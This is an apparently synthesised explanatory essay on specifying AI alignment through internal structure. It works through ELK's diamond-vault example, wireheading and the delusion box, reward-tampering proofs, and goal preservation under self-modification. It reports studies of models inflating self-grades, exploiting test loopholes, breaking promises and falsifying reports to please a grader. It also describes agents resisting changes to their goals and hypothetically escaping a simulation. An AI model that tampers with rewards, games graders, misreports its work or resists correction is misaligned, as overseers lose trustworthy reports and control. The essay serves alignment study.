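# Can Alignment Be Specified by an Agent's Internal Structure Alone?

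## What would it mean to specify alignment by structure alone?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Most researchers try to convey the content of those goals through written instructions, labelled examples or human ratings of behaviour. A smaller group looks for conditions on the agent's internal structure, such as its symbols, the relations in its model of the world, or what it can prove about itself. They hope that an agent meeting these conditions will keep its goal intact however much it learns and however often it rewrites itself. But a goal is usually about something outside the agent, such as a diamond it is supposed to guard.

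### The agent in the vault

In the standard picture, an agent receives an observation and takes an action at each step. It keeps a world model, which represents the states the world can be in and how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The model's ontology is the set of states and objects it uses to describe the world. A utility function ranks possible outcomes by giving each a number, and the agent chooses the action that its model predicts will score highest.

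*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes such an agent. It protects a diamond by operating a vault full of sensors and actuators, while the owner watches through a camera. A learned predictor takes the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. People rate how good the predicted footage looks, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and a search procedure picks the actions with the best predicted rating. Many of the candidate sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. Some of them keep the diamond on its pedestal, but others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage looks just as good.

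The agent and the owner may also describe the vault using different variables. Christiano and colleagues imagine an owner whose mental model has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The predictor instead has a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. Translating between these two models is easy, because one can search the points for the diamond and look up which of the owner's options covers that spot. Nobody knows how to write such a translation for a real learned model, and *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, calls this mapping between the two models the core difficulty. A related problem, the ontological crisis, arises when an agent's goal uses terms that its own improved world model no longer contains.

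### Utility, reward and four places to put a goal

A reward signal is a number delivered to a learning agent that its training or planning is designed to increase. Utility is also a number to be maximised, but a reward signal is an event in the world that some machinery has to produce. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) describe this machinery in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. It includes a program that computes the reward, typically on a nearby computer, a mechanism that feeds the program sensor data, and sometimes a channel through which a user can update it. The paper distinguishes the reward the agent receives from the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer had in mind. The two can differ because the machinery is part of the world the agent acts on.

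*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difference between a reward and a utility function with a box that scores outcomes. An agent that treats the score as a reward tries to get high output from the box, so breaking in and jamming the output at its maximum is an excellent plan. An agent that uses the score as a utility function runs each plan's predicted outcome through the box as it now stands. The same plan then scores badly, because the unjammed box gives no credit for jamming.

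A designer who wants the diamond kept safe can attach the goal to four different things:

- the environment, so that outcomes rank by whether the diamond is in the vault;
- observations, so that they rank by whether the camera frames show a diamond;
- internal states, so that they rank by whether some register in the agent's memory, the one meant to record that the diamond is safe, holds a 1;
- the reward signal, so that they rank by how large a number arrives.

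The four agree on an ordinary night, but they differ once the agent can loop the footage, overwrite the register or seize the device that issues the number. These are all forms of wireheading, which means raising the signal that stands for success without achieving it.

It looks as if the answer is to pick the environment. But according to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), an agent only ever has a model inferred from its interactions, so a utility function on that model is the best available substitute for one on the world itself. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, works the substitute out in two steps. From its history *h* of actions and observations the agent first infers the most probable model *q*. It then computes the utility of the history as an average over what may be going on out of sight:

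$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

Here *z* runs over the possible histories of the model's hidden states, and $u_q$ scores each pairing of a visible history with a hidden one. If all that matters is whether the diamond is in the vault now, scored 1 for yes and 0 for no, the sum equals the probability that it is there. Hibbard insists that *h* include the agent's actions as well as its observations. For example, if a thief is at the door and the agent switches the camera to an old recording, the frames will look fine. But the history will include the switch, so a decent model will assign a low probability to the diamond being there, and the utility will drop.

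Defining utility over "states" is not enough to stop an agent from gaining utility by tampering with its sensors. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an example in which the description of a state includes what the agent has done to its own sensors, and the utility function uses the reward after that distortion. The agent then gets maximum utility by clamping the reward at 1. So the function has to depend on the state of the world that the sensors measure. But the calculation represents that state only as *z*, a variable in a model, and nothing in the formula makes *z* refer to a diamond.

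### Isomorphism and automorphism

A simplified version of the vault has three states. In T, a thief is at the door, and the camera shows the thief. In D, the diamond is behind a bolted door, and the camera shows a diamond. In F, the diamond is gone, and the camera shows a recording of a diamond. The agent has two actions, *bolt* and *loop*. From T, *bolt* leads to D and *loop* leads to F. D and F are final states, which neither action changes.

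Suppose a train is waiting at a fork. Pulling a lever left sends it to the depot, pulling it right sends it to the quarry, and the train stays wherever it arrives. A signal is red while the train waits at the fork and green at either terminus. T corresponds to the fork, D to the depot and F to the quarry. *Bolt* corresponds to left, *loop* to right, the picture of the thief to red and the picture of the diamond to green. Each transition in the vault then corresponds to exactly one transition on the railway, and vice versa. This matching is an isomorphism, which *What Are Structural Properties?* (Korbmacher and Schiemer, 2017) defines in the usual way as a one-to-one correspondence between the elements of two systems that preserves every distinguished element, relation and function.

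An isomorphism of a system with itself is an automorphism, or symmetry, and *Addressing imperfect symmetry* (2023) defines the symmetries of a decision process this way. The vault has a symmetry that swaps D with F and *bolt* with *loop*, and leaves T fixed. It turns the transition from T to D under *bolt* into the transition from T to F under *loop*, which the vault already has. The observations also match, because the camera picture is the same in D and F.

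So far the vault has no goal in it. Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, require a symmetry *g* to preserve rewards *r* as well as transition probabilities *p*:

$$r(g\cdot s,\,g\cdot a)=r(s,a),\qquad p(g\cdot s'\mid g\cdot s,\,g\cdot a)=p(s'\mid s,a)$$

for every state *s*, action *a* and next state *s′*. Let the reward depend on the camera, so that D and F both earn 1. Then the exchange is a symmetry of the whole decision process, goal included. Mazouz and colleagues have the learner treat symmetric states as one, which reduces the number of episodes it needs, and a policy that is optimal in the shrunken problem is still optimal in the full one. On a game board that looks the same from two sides this is pure gain. In the vault it means that bolting the door and faking the footage are the same move. If the utility depends on the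 diamond instead, 1 for D and 0 for F, the exchange no longer preserves it and the symmetry is gone.

### What survives relabelling

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called a property of relations structural if, whenever it applies to one relation, it applies to every relation isomorphic to it. Korbmacher and Schiemer extend the idea to whole systems and their elements, and it carries over to agents with little change. A condition on an agent is structural if relabeling everything the condition mentions, one-to-one, doesn't change whether it holds.

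The condition "exactly one final state has utility 1, and a single action leads there from the start" is structural. It is true of both an agent that guards the diamond and a train dispatcher who prefers the depot. "The state with utility 1 has a diamond in it" is not structural, since it is true of the guard but false of the dispatcher. A harder case is a forger, an agent with the guard's world model but with utility 1 on F and 0 on D. Swapping D with F and *bolt* with *loop*, and moving the utilities with their states, turns the guard's structure into the forger's. Any condition that survives this relabelling is therefore true of both agents or false of both.

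Korbmacher and Schiemer explain why a simpler test, which checks a condition only against the symmetries of the one system at hand, is too easy to pass. The only symmetry of the natural numbers is the trivial one that leaves every number where it is, so every property of numbers passes, including being somebody's favourite. The guard's model is just as rigid. Once D has utility 1 and F has 0, no symmetry moves any state, so "has a diamond in it" passes too. That property is ruled out only by comparing the model with a different system, such as the railway.

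### Three grades of structural condition

Whether a matching counts as an isomorphism depends on which features it must preserve, and the definition of isomorphism takes the list of features as given. Proposals about agents use three different lists.

A syntactic condition depends only on the form of the symbols, meaning which strings occur and which follow from which by the rules. "The agent never asserts both a sentence and its negation" is syntactic, and so is "the successor's utility function has the same text as the present one". Replacing "diamond" with "turnip" throughout would not change whether either condition holds. Syntactic conditions can also draw finer distinctions than anyone needs, such as between a program that computes *d* + *d* and one that computes 2*d*.

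A relational condition depends on which states in the world model lead to which others, with what probability, and how the utility function ranks them. It does not depend on the text. The conditions on the guard, the forger and the dispatcher were all relational.

An interface-fixed condition uses the same relations, but the sensor and motor symbols keep their identity, so *bolt* must correspond to *bolt*. Only the states in between can be relabelled. D and F can't be exchanged, because *bolt* leads from T to D and never to F. This distinguishes the guard from the forger, since only the guard favours the state that *bolt* leads to.

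Reinforcement learning researchers know this last distinction from work on shrinking decision problems. Joosten and Küfer (2022), in *Hidden Symmetries and Model Reduction in Markov Decision Processes*, compare symmetry with bisimulation, which merges states that can simulate each other, action by action, under the same action names. A tic-tac-toe or Go position is essentially the same after a rotation of the board. Symmetry can merge the rotated positions because it renames the moves along with the positions, but bisimulation cannot, because a move in the top left corner has a different name from a move in the top right. Joosten and Küfer count this dependence on names as a weakness, which it is for saving computation, but someone who needs to tell *bolt* from *loop* will want to keep it.

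Is an interface-fixed condition still an internal one? It is a border case. Inside the agent, *bolt* is a label on an output channel, and holding the label fixed mentions nothing beyond the agent. But the only reason to care about the label is that the channel runs to an actual bolt. Suppose an installer crosses the two wires. Every internal fact is as before, labels included, yet when the agent sends *bolt* the camera switches to the recording and the thief walks in. The agent sees a diamond either way, so no camera frame will ever correct its model. The fixed labels were doing their work with the help of the wiring. The wiring is an external anchor: something outside the agent's internal structure that helps to fix what its symbols or goals are about. (Semantic externalism is the view that what a thought is about depends in general on such outside facts.)

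### Why look inside at all

Internal conditions are appealing in practice because somebody could check them without waiting to see what the agent does in the world. An inspector might read a safety condition off a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or a mathematician might prove it from an agent's source code. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* argues that training affects a network's behaviour only through its weights, so it should be possible to explain any given behaviour from the weights and the inputs alone. The centre acknowledges that it does not yet have an adequate notion of "explanation".

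Internal conditions also don't require a list of human values. Hibbard suggests that a utility function might mention people's health, wealth and happiness, as well as company debts, GDP, pollutant concentrations and crop yields. Each item needs a description that will match something in a model the agent hasn't learned yet. Demski and Garrabrant add that even locating the humans is hard to do robustly, and that an agent which correctly locates value in humans might drug them to make their preferences easier to satisfy. "Anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked," they write. A condition that doesn't refer to a repository of value at least avoids creating such a target outside the agent.

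### Persistence and content

One might want a guarantee of persistence, meaning that the agent still has the goal it started with after learning, upgrading or rewriting itself. One might also want a guarantee of content, meaning that the goal is the one its designers meant, about the things they meant. An agent can have either property without the other. If the forger carries its preference for F unchanged through a thousand upgrades, its goal persists perfectly but still has the wrong content. A guard that protects the diamond today and loses interest next month has the right goal at first but doesn't keep it.

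Hibbard's paper addresses both persistence and content. For persistence, Hibbard proves that, under some usual assumptions, an agent able to modify its utility function will not choose to. For content, he relies on descriptions supplied by the designer (text, images, sounds, mathematical specifications) that must match structures in the learned model. If they match nothing, the agent fails or keeps searching, and Hibbard says the approach will not work in arbitrary environments. The proof does not help with the matching, since an agent whose descriptions match the wrong structures has the same reason to leave its utility function alone.

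*Structural Alignment I* (McFadzean, 2025), which lists ChatGPT 5.2 as a co-author, separates an agent's structure from the content of its goals more sharply than most. McFadzean argues that once an agent can revise its own goals and how it evaluates them, designers can no longer set its values from outside as a fixed target. The paper therefore places its conditions on agency itself. Changes to the agent must pass through its own evaluation, each later evaluator must descend causally from the earlier one, and the standards for interpreting goals must not corrupt themselves. These conditions don't specify what the goals are, and McFadzean states that the scheme "does not guarantee benevolence, human survival, or favorable outcomes". A misaligned agent that met them would stay misaligned, and an owner who had installed such an agent by mistake would lose even the chance that a later upgrade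 might happen to break it. McFadzean accepts this, and treats giving the agent a good goal to begin with as a separate problem that can't be solved by counting on a misaligned agent to fall apart.

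## What goes wrong when a goal is defined on the agent's own signals?

Suppose the designer of the vault defines the agent's goal as maximizing its total reward. Each night a program on a nearby computer checks the camera frames and sends the agent a reward of 1 if they show the diamond and 0 if they don't. The agent learns a model of what affects this reward. At first the model covers bolts and thieves. With more experience it also covers the camera, the program and the cable from the computer, because those affect the reward too. The planner then chooses the plan with the highest predicted total reward. Say that guarding the diamond well averages 0.9 a night, because some thieves get past the bolts, while splicing the cable yields 1 every night. The agent splices the cable, because the diamond matters to the comparison only through its effect on the reward, and it has no effect once the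 cable is spliced.

The agent has made no mistake, and its model of the cable is correct. A less intelligent agent, whose model left out the cable, would have kept guarding.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked how far this problem extends beyond rewards. They put a box between the agent and the world. Everything the world sends passes through a program in the box before it reaches the agent, and the agent writes the program. Each action therefore has two parts, an act on the world and a piece of code for the box. At first, the code lets everything through unchanged.

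The paper compares four idealised agents that plan in the same way and differ only in what they count as utility and how they weight the future. Three of the four use the box.

The reinforcement learner has the box replace the incoming reward with a 1. It does this once it is confident enough that the box exists. If *P* is the probability it gives to that, and $\bar r$ is its average reward from honest work, then the box is worth more than *P* and honest work is worth less than $1-P(1-\bar r)$. So the agent switches no later than when

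$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

For a guard that averages 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91. Doing the job well raises the threshold slightly, but the agent can keep exploring until it exceeds it.

The goal-seeker gets its utility once, when its observations show that it has reached the goal, and the value halves with each step of delay. If actually reaching the goal takes ten steps and the box can produce a convincing string of observations in seven, the box has the higher expected utility as soon as *P* exceeds one eighth. The prediction-seeker earns utility each time it correctly guesses its next observation. It earns more from a box that repeats the same frame forever than from the real world, where some observations keep surprising it.

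The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their observations, which blinds them, whereas the reinforcement learner only has to alter one number, its reward, and can still observe the rest of the world. Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In their simplest case, the only possible replacement is a simpleton program that always makes the box output zero. The agent with the box now gets a reward of 1 as long as its code stays intact, so its best policy is that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. Such an agent would vigorously defend a goal that has nothing to do with diamonds.

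### An internal goal that resists the box

The fourth agent seeks knowledge. Its utility is the negative of the prior probability it gave to its whole history, measured at a fixed point in the future. It does best with a history it had thought unlikely, because such a history rules out many of the environments it had considered possible. The agent wrote the box's program, so it learns nothing about the world behind the box from the output. Ring and Orseau argue that it will therefore not use the box consistently. They argue this for a version of the agent that already knows the true environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly.

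The knowledge-seeking agent's goal is as internal as the others. Its utility depends only on its history and its prior, and renaming every observation one-to-one in both would leave the utility of each history unchanged. So defining a goal on the agent's own signals does not by itself make wireheading inevitable. The knowledge-seeker is protected because it can't manufacture the information it seeks. It is hard for an agent to surprise itself with a program it has just written, whereas a reward-seeking agent can write itself a reward of 1.

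According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, this protection works only if the box cannot produce all observations at random with equal probability. A box that could do so would supply endless static, and every frame of it would be improbable. The same weakness appears without a box. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an agent that maximises the entropy of what it sees (roughly, its unpredictability) gets distracted by noise in a random environment instead of working out which environment it is in. A variant seeks expected information gain instead. It gets nothing from watching a fair coin toss, because the toss does not help it tell one environment from another.

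Neither version of the knowledge-seeker has the goal of guarding the owner's vault, and either may well learn more from a burglary than from a quiet night. Hibbard similarly objects that the knowledge-seeker's utility is very specialised and that people will want to give agents other goals. Unlike the other three agents, the knowledge-seeker stays engaged with the world, but the designer had to give up the choice of goal to achieve this.

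### When seizing the signal is optimal

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a lemma for the reward case. They distinguish the implemented reward, which depends on observations, from the intended reward, which depends on the true state. Task-focused actions can change the observations only by changing the state. The lemma assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that some action $a_w$ is always available and produces an observed reward of 1 whatever the state, and that no task-focused action has an expected reward above some bound $r_{\text{task}}$ below 1.

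Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the most an agent in state *s* can expect in total if it takes action *a* now and acts optimally afterwards, with rewards shrinking by a factor *γ* for each step of delay. Taking $a_w$ forever earns 1 + *γ* + *γ*² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − *γ*), and no policy can do better. That total is a 1 now and *γ*/(1 − *γ*) from then on. A task-focused action earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ now, and its future is worth at most the same *γ*/(1 − *γ*). The futures cancel, which leaves

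$$Q(s,a_w)-Q(s,a)\ \ge\ 1-r_{\text{task}}>0$$

The proof does not use the intended reward, so the result would hold whatever the designer had in mind. It would also hold with better guarding, as long as the guarding was still imperfect. For example, a guard that averages 0.99 still loses 0.01 on average each time it guards.

To test this on language models, Africa and Ting had a model answer a question and then grade its own answer. In the self-grading condition, the grade was the reward. In the "honest" condition, the model graded itself using the same prompts, but the reward came from an outside measure of correctness. In the control condition, the model did not grade itself, and the reward again came from outside. They trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic,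 and writing one-sentence summaries of news stories, which were scored by word overlap with a reference summary.

Grade inflation is the average grade minus the average accuracy. Under self-grading, it reached about 0.92 on summaries and about 0.20 on film reviews. In the honest condition, it was about 0.55 on summaries and near zero or negative on film reviews and arithmetic. So more than half of the inflation on summaries occurred without any incentive, and control of the reward added about 0.37. The 0.55 may overstate how much the models overrate their work, since Llama scored only about 0.20 on summaries in the control condition, and a readable summary can share few words with the reference and so score low. It is harder to dismiss the fall in quality under self-grading, where Llama's reward on summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy fell to about 0.05.

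The experiment builds in the lemma's assumptions that a top grade is always available and that nothing else is rewarded. It does show that ordinary training leads a model to the top grade within a few hundred steps. Mistral still scored 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can learn to cheat without losing its ability to do arithmetic.

### A capped reward

If the lemma works by letting the agent collect 1s forever, an obvious fix is to limit how much the signal can ever pay. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a reward of this kind, modelled on hunger. The agent has three needs, for exploring, grasping and opening things, which grow over time and which suitable actions relieve. Its drive *D* is the sum of the squares of the needs, and each step pays the amount by which the drive falls. When the payments are added up, everything in the middle cancels:

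$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-D_T\ \le\ D_0=0.75$$

Every need starts at 0.5, so an agent can collect at most 0.75 of relief in an episode, with or without discounting. The agent also earns a task reward for finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal square. This reward is worth nearly 1 if the agent is quick.

Metoyer then gave the agent an extra action that set all three needs to zero. This is wireheading, but the cap still applies, so an agent that only presses the button gets at most 0.75. To see how much solving the task could earn, Metoyer searched for the shortest solution to each of 200 sampled layouts and replayed it with the reward switched on. With the button available, the best of these routes pressed it once or twice before going on to the goal and earned at least 1.462 on every layout, so the optimal policy tampers a little but still solves the task.

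The trained agents rarely solved the task when they had the button. Metoyer trained them with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time towards the end of training. With the button, 2 of 80 runs solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it, using the same random seeds. In a second environment, the figures were 0 of 20 with the button and 20 of 20 without it. The calculation of the optimum assumes that the agent can see the whole layout, whereas the trained agents saw only a seven-by-seven patch of squares. But the agents without the button had the same limited view and still solved the task in most runs.

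The failure therefore lies with the learner. The failed policies were close to random, and in some settings they pressed the button less often than a random policy would, which doesn't quite fit the explanation that PPO learned to tamper. Most had reached the goal by chance early on but never learned to return to it. Metoyer's untested explanation is that an agent pressing at random already collects nearly all the available relief, and that this small, steady reward drowns out the rare reward for reaching the goal. Consistent with this, the trained policies collected 93–96% of the cap.

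A penalty of 0.1 for each press raised the number of solved runs in one setting from 1 of 20 to 20 of 20, while a penalty of 0.01 raised it only to 3. So a modest penalty can repair this failure, provided that the designer knows which action to penalize. In the vault, the designer would have to know about the cable before the agent finds it.

### Judging futures by the present goal

Another repair changes only how the planner uses the signal. Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that an agent should judge each predicted future with the utility function it has now, which is the second way of using the scoring box in *Embedded Agency*. Splicing the cable then scores badly because the predicted future contains no diamond. An agent that is uncertain about its utility function can keep several candidates, weight them by how well they fit the evidence, and average their scores. Judging futures by its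 current function also gives an agent that can rewrite itself a reason to leave that function unchanged.

Dewey's agent, known as an observation-utility agent, can still score well by using a delusion box. If its present function evaluates camera frames, a future full of faked frames scores well. Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) describes a system that has learned from examples to recognise a finished bridge. An agent can satisfy this system by playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera, whether the agent maximises rewards or consults its present function.

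Hibbard therefore applies the utility function to a learned model of the world, and his first worked example shows why such an agent doesn't use the box. The environment has three variables, *s*, *r* and *v*, each true or false. The agent sees *s* and *v* but not *r*, and it scores a point whenever it guesses *r* correctly. It can also use the box to overwrite what it sees. The value of *r* is always whatever *s* was one step earlier, so an agent that keeps observing *s* knows *r*. But *s* randomly breaks its regular pattern one time in a hundred, and an agent that has overwritten its observations will miss these breaks. Its guesses gradually become little better than chance, and its expected score falls towards a half. The agent's model predicts this loss, so the agent leaves its observations unaltered.

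In this example, the agent has a reason to keep its observations accurate because it needs them to score. Hibbard points out that in a deterministic world, an agent that had learned the rules would no longer need observations, so the argument would give it no reason to protect them. He also offers demonstrations rather than a general proof, and they work only if the phrase "the environment variable that is not observed" refers to exactly one variable in the learned model.

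The model also has to be accurate. In a separate note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepts this but replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler and more urgent problems than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. That is a fair reply for gross errors, but it is less reassuring for a model that recognises pistols and is wrong about one obscure way of fooling a camera, because a planner that searches through many plans will tend to find one that the model wrongly rates highly.

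Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use causal influence diagrams in their paper on reward tampering to work out which repair blocks which kind of tampering. Such a diagram has nodes for relevant factors, such as the agent's actions, the state of the world, the reward function in use and the reward, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can gain by influencing a node only if a path of arrows leads from its actions to that node and on to the quantity it maximises. In the vault, one path runs through the program that computes the reward. Dewey's repair cuts this path, because future versions of the program no longer affect how the agent scores a plan. Another path runs through the camera frames that the program reads. Tampering along this path is the delusion box problem, which Hibbard's repair is meant to block. Metoyer classes the button in the hunger experiments as this second kind of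 tampering, because it changed the needs that the reward function read without changing the function.

A path remains if the owner can update the program by giving feedback, because the agent can also influence the owner.

### The easy problem and the hard problem

Demski calls the first of these difficulties the easy problem of wireheading. A reward maximiser has an incentive to hack whatever feeds it rewards. One could try to punish every attempt at hacking, but *Stable Pointers to Value II* argues that the designer would have to foresee all the attempts, while the agent keeps getting smarter and the punishments stay the same. An observation-utility agent evaluates plans in a way that removes the incentive to hack, so the designer doesn't have to foresee these attempts.

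The problem becomes hard when nobody can write down the utility function and the agent has to learn it from people. Suppose the vault's agent maximises the owner's satisfaction, evaluating plans with its present utility function and an accurate model of the world. It has no reason to tamper with the cable or the camera. But it could raise the owner's satisfaction by persuading the owner to care less about diamonds, or by giving the owner a sedative. Its present utility function would count both plans as full successes because it measures satisfaction. Training the agent on labelled examples doesn't solve the problem either, since the agent could learn to pursue "whatever people labelled as success", which fits the labels at least as well as success itself does.

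The delusion box doesn't fit neatly into this division. Demski has suggested splitting it the same way, into an easy half, which is solved by defining utility on a good model, and a hard half, which is that no agent has a perfect model.

Demski also describes how an easy problem can turn into a hard one. Suppose an AI's goal is to do whatever an idealised society would decide on after long reflection. The AI can't run the society, so it has to reason about what the society would conclude. It might work out that the society would simulate the real world to inform its decision, and that the simulation would contain a copy of the AI that makes the same decisions it does. If the copy could break out of the simulation and take over the society's deliberations, the AI could in effect choose its own utility function, and it would choose one that is easy to satisfy. This could happen without anyone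 touching the box that holds the function, because the agent is uncertain about the function's output and its own decision helps determine that output.

### Is reward the goal at all?

The arguments so far assume an agent that tries to maximise its reward or some function it consults. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks that both of Demski's problems rest on a misunderstanding of reinforcement learning. In training, a reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. If an agent is rewarded early in training for walking up to diamonds and protecting them, training will strengthen whatever in the network made it do that, and this may amount to caring about diamonds. The agent need not know that rewards exist. When it learns about them later, it will judge the discovery by the values it already has, and an agent that cares about diamonds has no reason to splice the cable. On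 this view, the timing of rewards matters as well as what they reward. An agent whose values form early could switch off its own learning to protect them.

Demski accepted part of this, agreeing that Dewey had wrongly argued that reinforcement learners try to seize their reward by definition. Demski's worry is about what training can rule out. Suppose two agents are equally able, but one cares about diamonds and the other tracks whatever process hands out the rewards. The second will do at least as well as the first on every reward that training can give, including rewards for not touching the cable, so no feedback can favor the first agent over the second.

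*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* reaches a similar conclusion for an idealised agent that treats its observations as information about its goal. When the agent receives a large reward, it may conclude that some fact about the world pleased its designers, or that the sending of the reward did. No observation can refute the second hypothesis. Turner would reply that trained agents don't hold hypotheses about what their reward means, and that asking how well their motives predict the reward is a category mistake.

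The two also disagree about whether the order of training matters. Demski suspected, with low confidence, that a large network contains all the candidate motives from the start and that training only shifts the balance between them, so teaching the agent to care about diamonds first would help little. Demski thought this more likely for language models than for reinforcement learning in general. Turner answered that this argument proves too much, since an agent that stopped its own learning would plainly keep whatever it cared about at that moment. That is true, but it helps only if the agent cares about diamonds when it stops. Neither argument settles what a given training run will produce, though researchers can measure it.

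### What the measurements found

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the evidence for reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward, as "weakly plausible". But they based that rating on two studies, and their review only covers systems available up to mid-2025. Newer work examines more directly what models do with their beliefs about reward.

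Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, build Turner's point into their definition of reward-seeking. A model counts as reward-seeking only if it represents its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, and its beliefs about the grader guide what it does. Earning high rewards is not enough. To measure reward-seeking, they change a model's beliefs by training one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which describe a grader that prefers one thing and a company leadership that prefers the opposite. They train a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The model is reward-seeking to the extent that each copy does what its documents say the grader prefers.

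The method needed two authorities with opposing preferences. In early trials with one authority at a time, models tended to infer that everyone else wanted the same thing, so a model that served its users looked just like one that served the grader. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, where a capable model might recognise a test. They checked the method on three models, trained to please the grader, the users and the leadership respectively, and it mostly identified whom each model was trained to please. It did worst with the user-pleasing model, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations.

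They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Some of the preferences were trivial, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while the outcomes of conflicts between the other authorities changed little.

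In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it did so:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Reading documents that said the grader wanted the task finished barely changed how often the late checkpoint broke its promise. Reading that the grader wanted honesty led it to keep its promise nine times in ten. Its honesty therefore depended on what it thought the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model had to falsify a report to succeed, showed the same pattern.

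The early checkpoint at least partly supports Turner. It too had been through reinforcement learning, but its beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by only 16 percentage points. The late checkpoint shifted by 78, which counts against the hope that early values will hold as training continues. Højmark and colleagues explain the trend much as Demski would: a model that correctly anticipates the grader scores well, and training cannot penalise it for its motive. Their results on a second model, gpt-oss-120b, fit this explanation. A version that had learned to cheat on tests shifted by an average of 86 points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the original.

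*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) also gives evidence of how the tendency develops, using coding models trained against a flawed set of tests. The models learned to predict what the tests would accept before they began to exploit the flaws extensively, and when the researchers closed some of the loopholes, the models exploited the remaining ones. Højmark and colleagues cite a related Anthropic finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which shows that the model was using that representation.

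These models did what they believed would score well, but none of them took control of the scoring itself, and the o3 checkpoints lacked the safety training that a released model would get. We also can't tell from the measurements why a model follows its grader, because two possible motives lead to the same behavior as long as somebody is grading. The model may want approval for its own sake, in which case it has nothing to aim at when no grader is present. Or it may have some other goal and seek approval so that training won't change that goal.

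## Can an agent be proved to keep its goal when it rewrites itself?

An agent that expects somebody to change its goal has a reason to prevent the change, whatever the goal is. Suppose the guard learns that its owner plans to make it care about stamps. After the change, it would leave to look for stamps, and a thief would take the diamond. The guard judges that future by its current goal, so it counts the change as a loss and tries to stop it. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, describes several such "drives", tendencies that a sufficiently advanced system will have unless something explicitly counteracts them.

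Omohundro also expects self-improving systems to clarify their goals by turning them into utility functions. Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a talk on the same paper, describes a chess program that also has to play checkers. Before it acts, it must decide how to weigh one game against the other. If nobody has told it how, the weighting it chooses becomes part of its goal. So the goal the agent then protects may differ slightly from the one its designers gave it.

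The argument that an agent will protect its goal assumes that the agent judges the future by its present goal and foresees how a change would affect its behaviour. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses what happens when either assumption fails.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

In their model, the agent chooses an action in the world at each step, and also the utility function it will use at the next step. It can install any function at any time. The functions depend only on actions in the world and on observations, so none of them penalises rewriting as such. The agent picks the option with the highest *Q*, again an expected total discounted by *γ*. There are three candidate definitions of *Q*, which the paper calls hedonistic, ignorant and realistic:

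$$\begin{aligned}
Q^{\text{he}}&=\mathbb{E}\big[u_{t+1}(h')+\gamma V^{\text{he},\,\pi}(h')\big]\\
Q^{\text{ig}}&=\mathbb{E}\big[u_{t}(h')+\gamma V^{\text{ig},\,\pi}(h')\big]\\
Q^{\text{re}}&=\mathbb{E}\big[u_{t}(h')+\gamma V^{\text{re},\,\pi_{t+1}}(h')\big]
\end{aligned}$$

Here *h′* is the history up to and including the next observation, $u_t$ is the present utility function, and $u_{t+1}$ is the one the agent is about to install. *V* is the value of everything that comes later. Its superscript is the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that the agent expects to follow, either the present policy *π* or the policy after the rewrite, $\pi_{t+1}$.

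A hedonistic agent scores each future outcome with the utility function it will have at that time. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes that rewriting itself won't change how it acts. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it correctly predicts how it will act after a rewrite.

For example, suppose the guard averages 0.9 a night, *γ* is 0.9, and the guard could install a function that always returns 1. It would then have no reason to guard anything, so suppose its average falls to 0.5 from the next night on.

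| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of installing the constant function |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 9 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 9 | 9 |
| Realistic | 9 | 5.4 |

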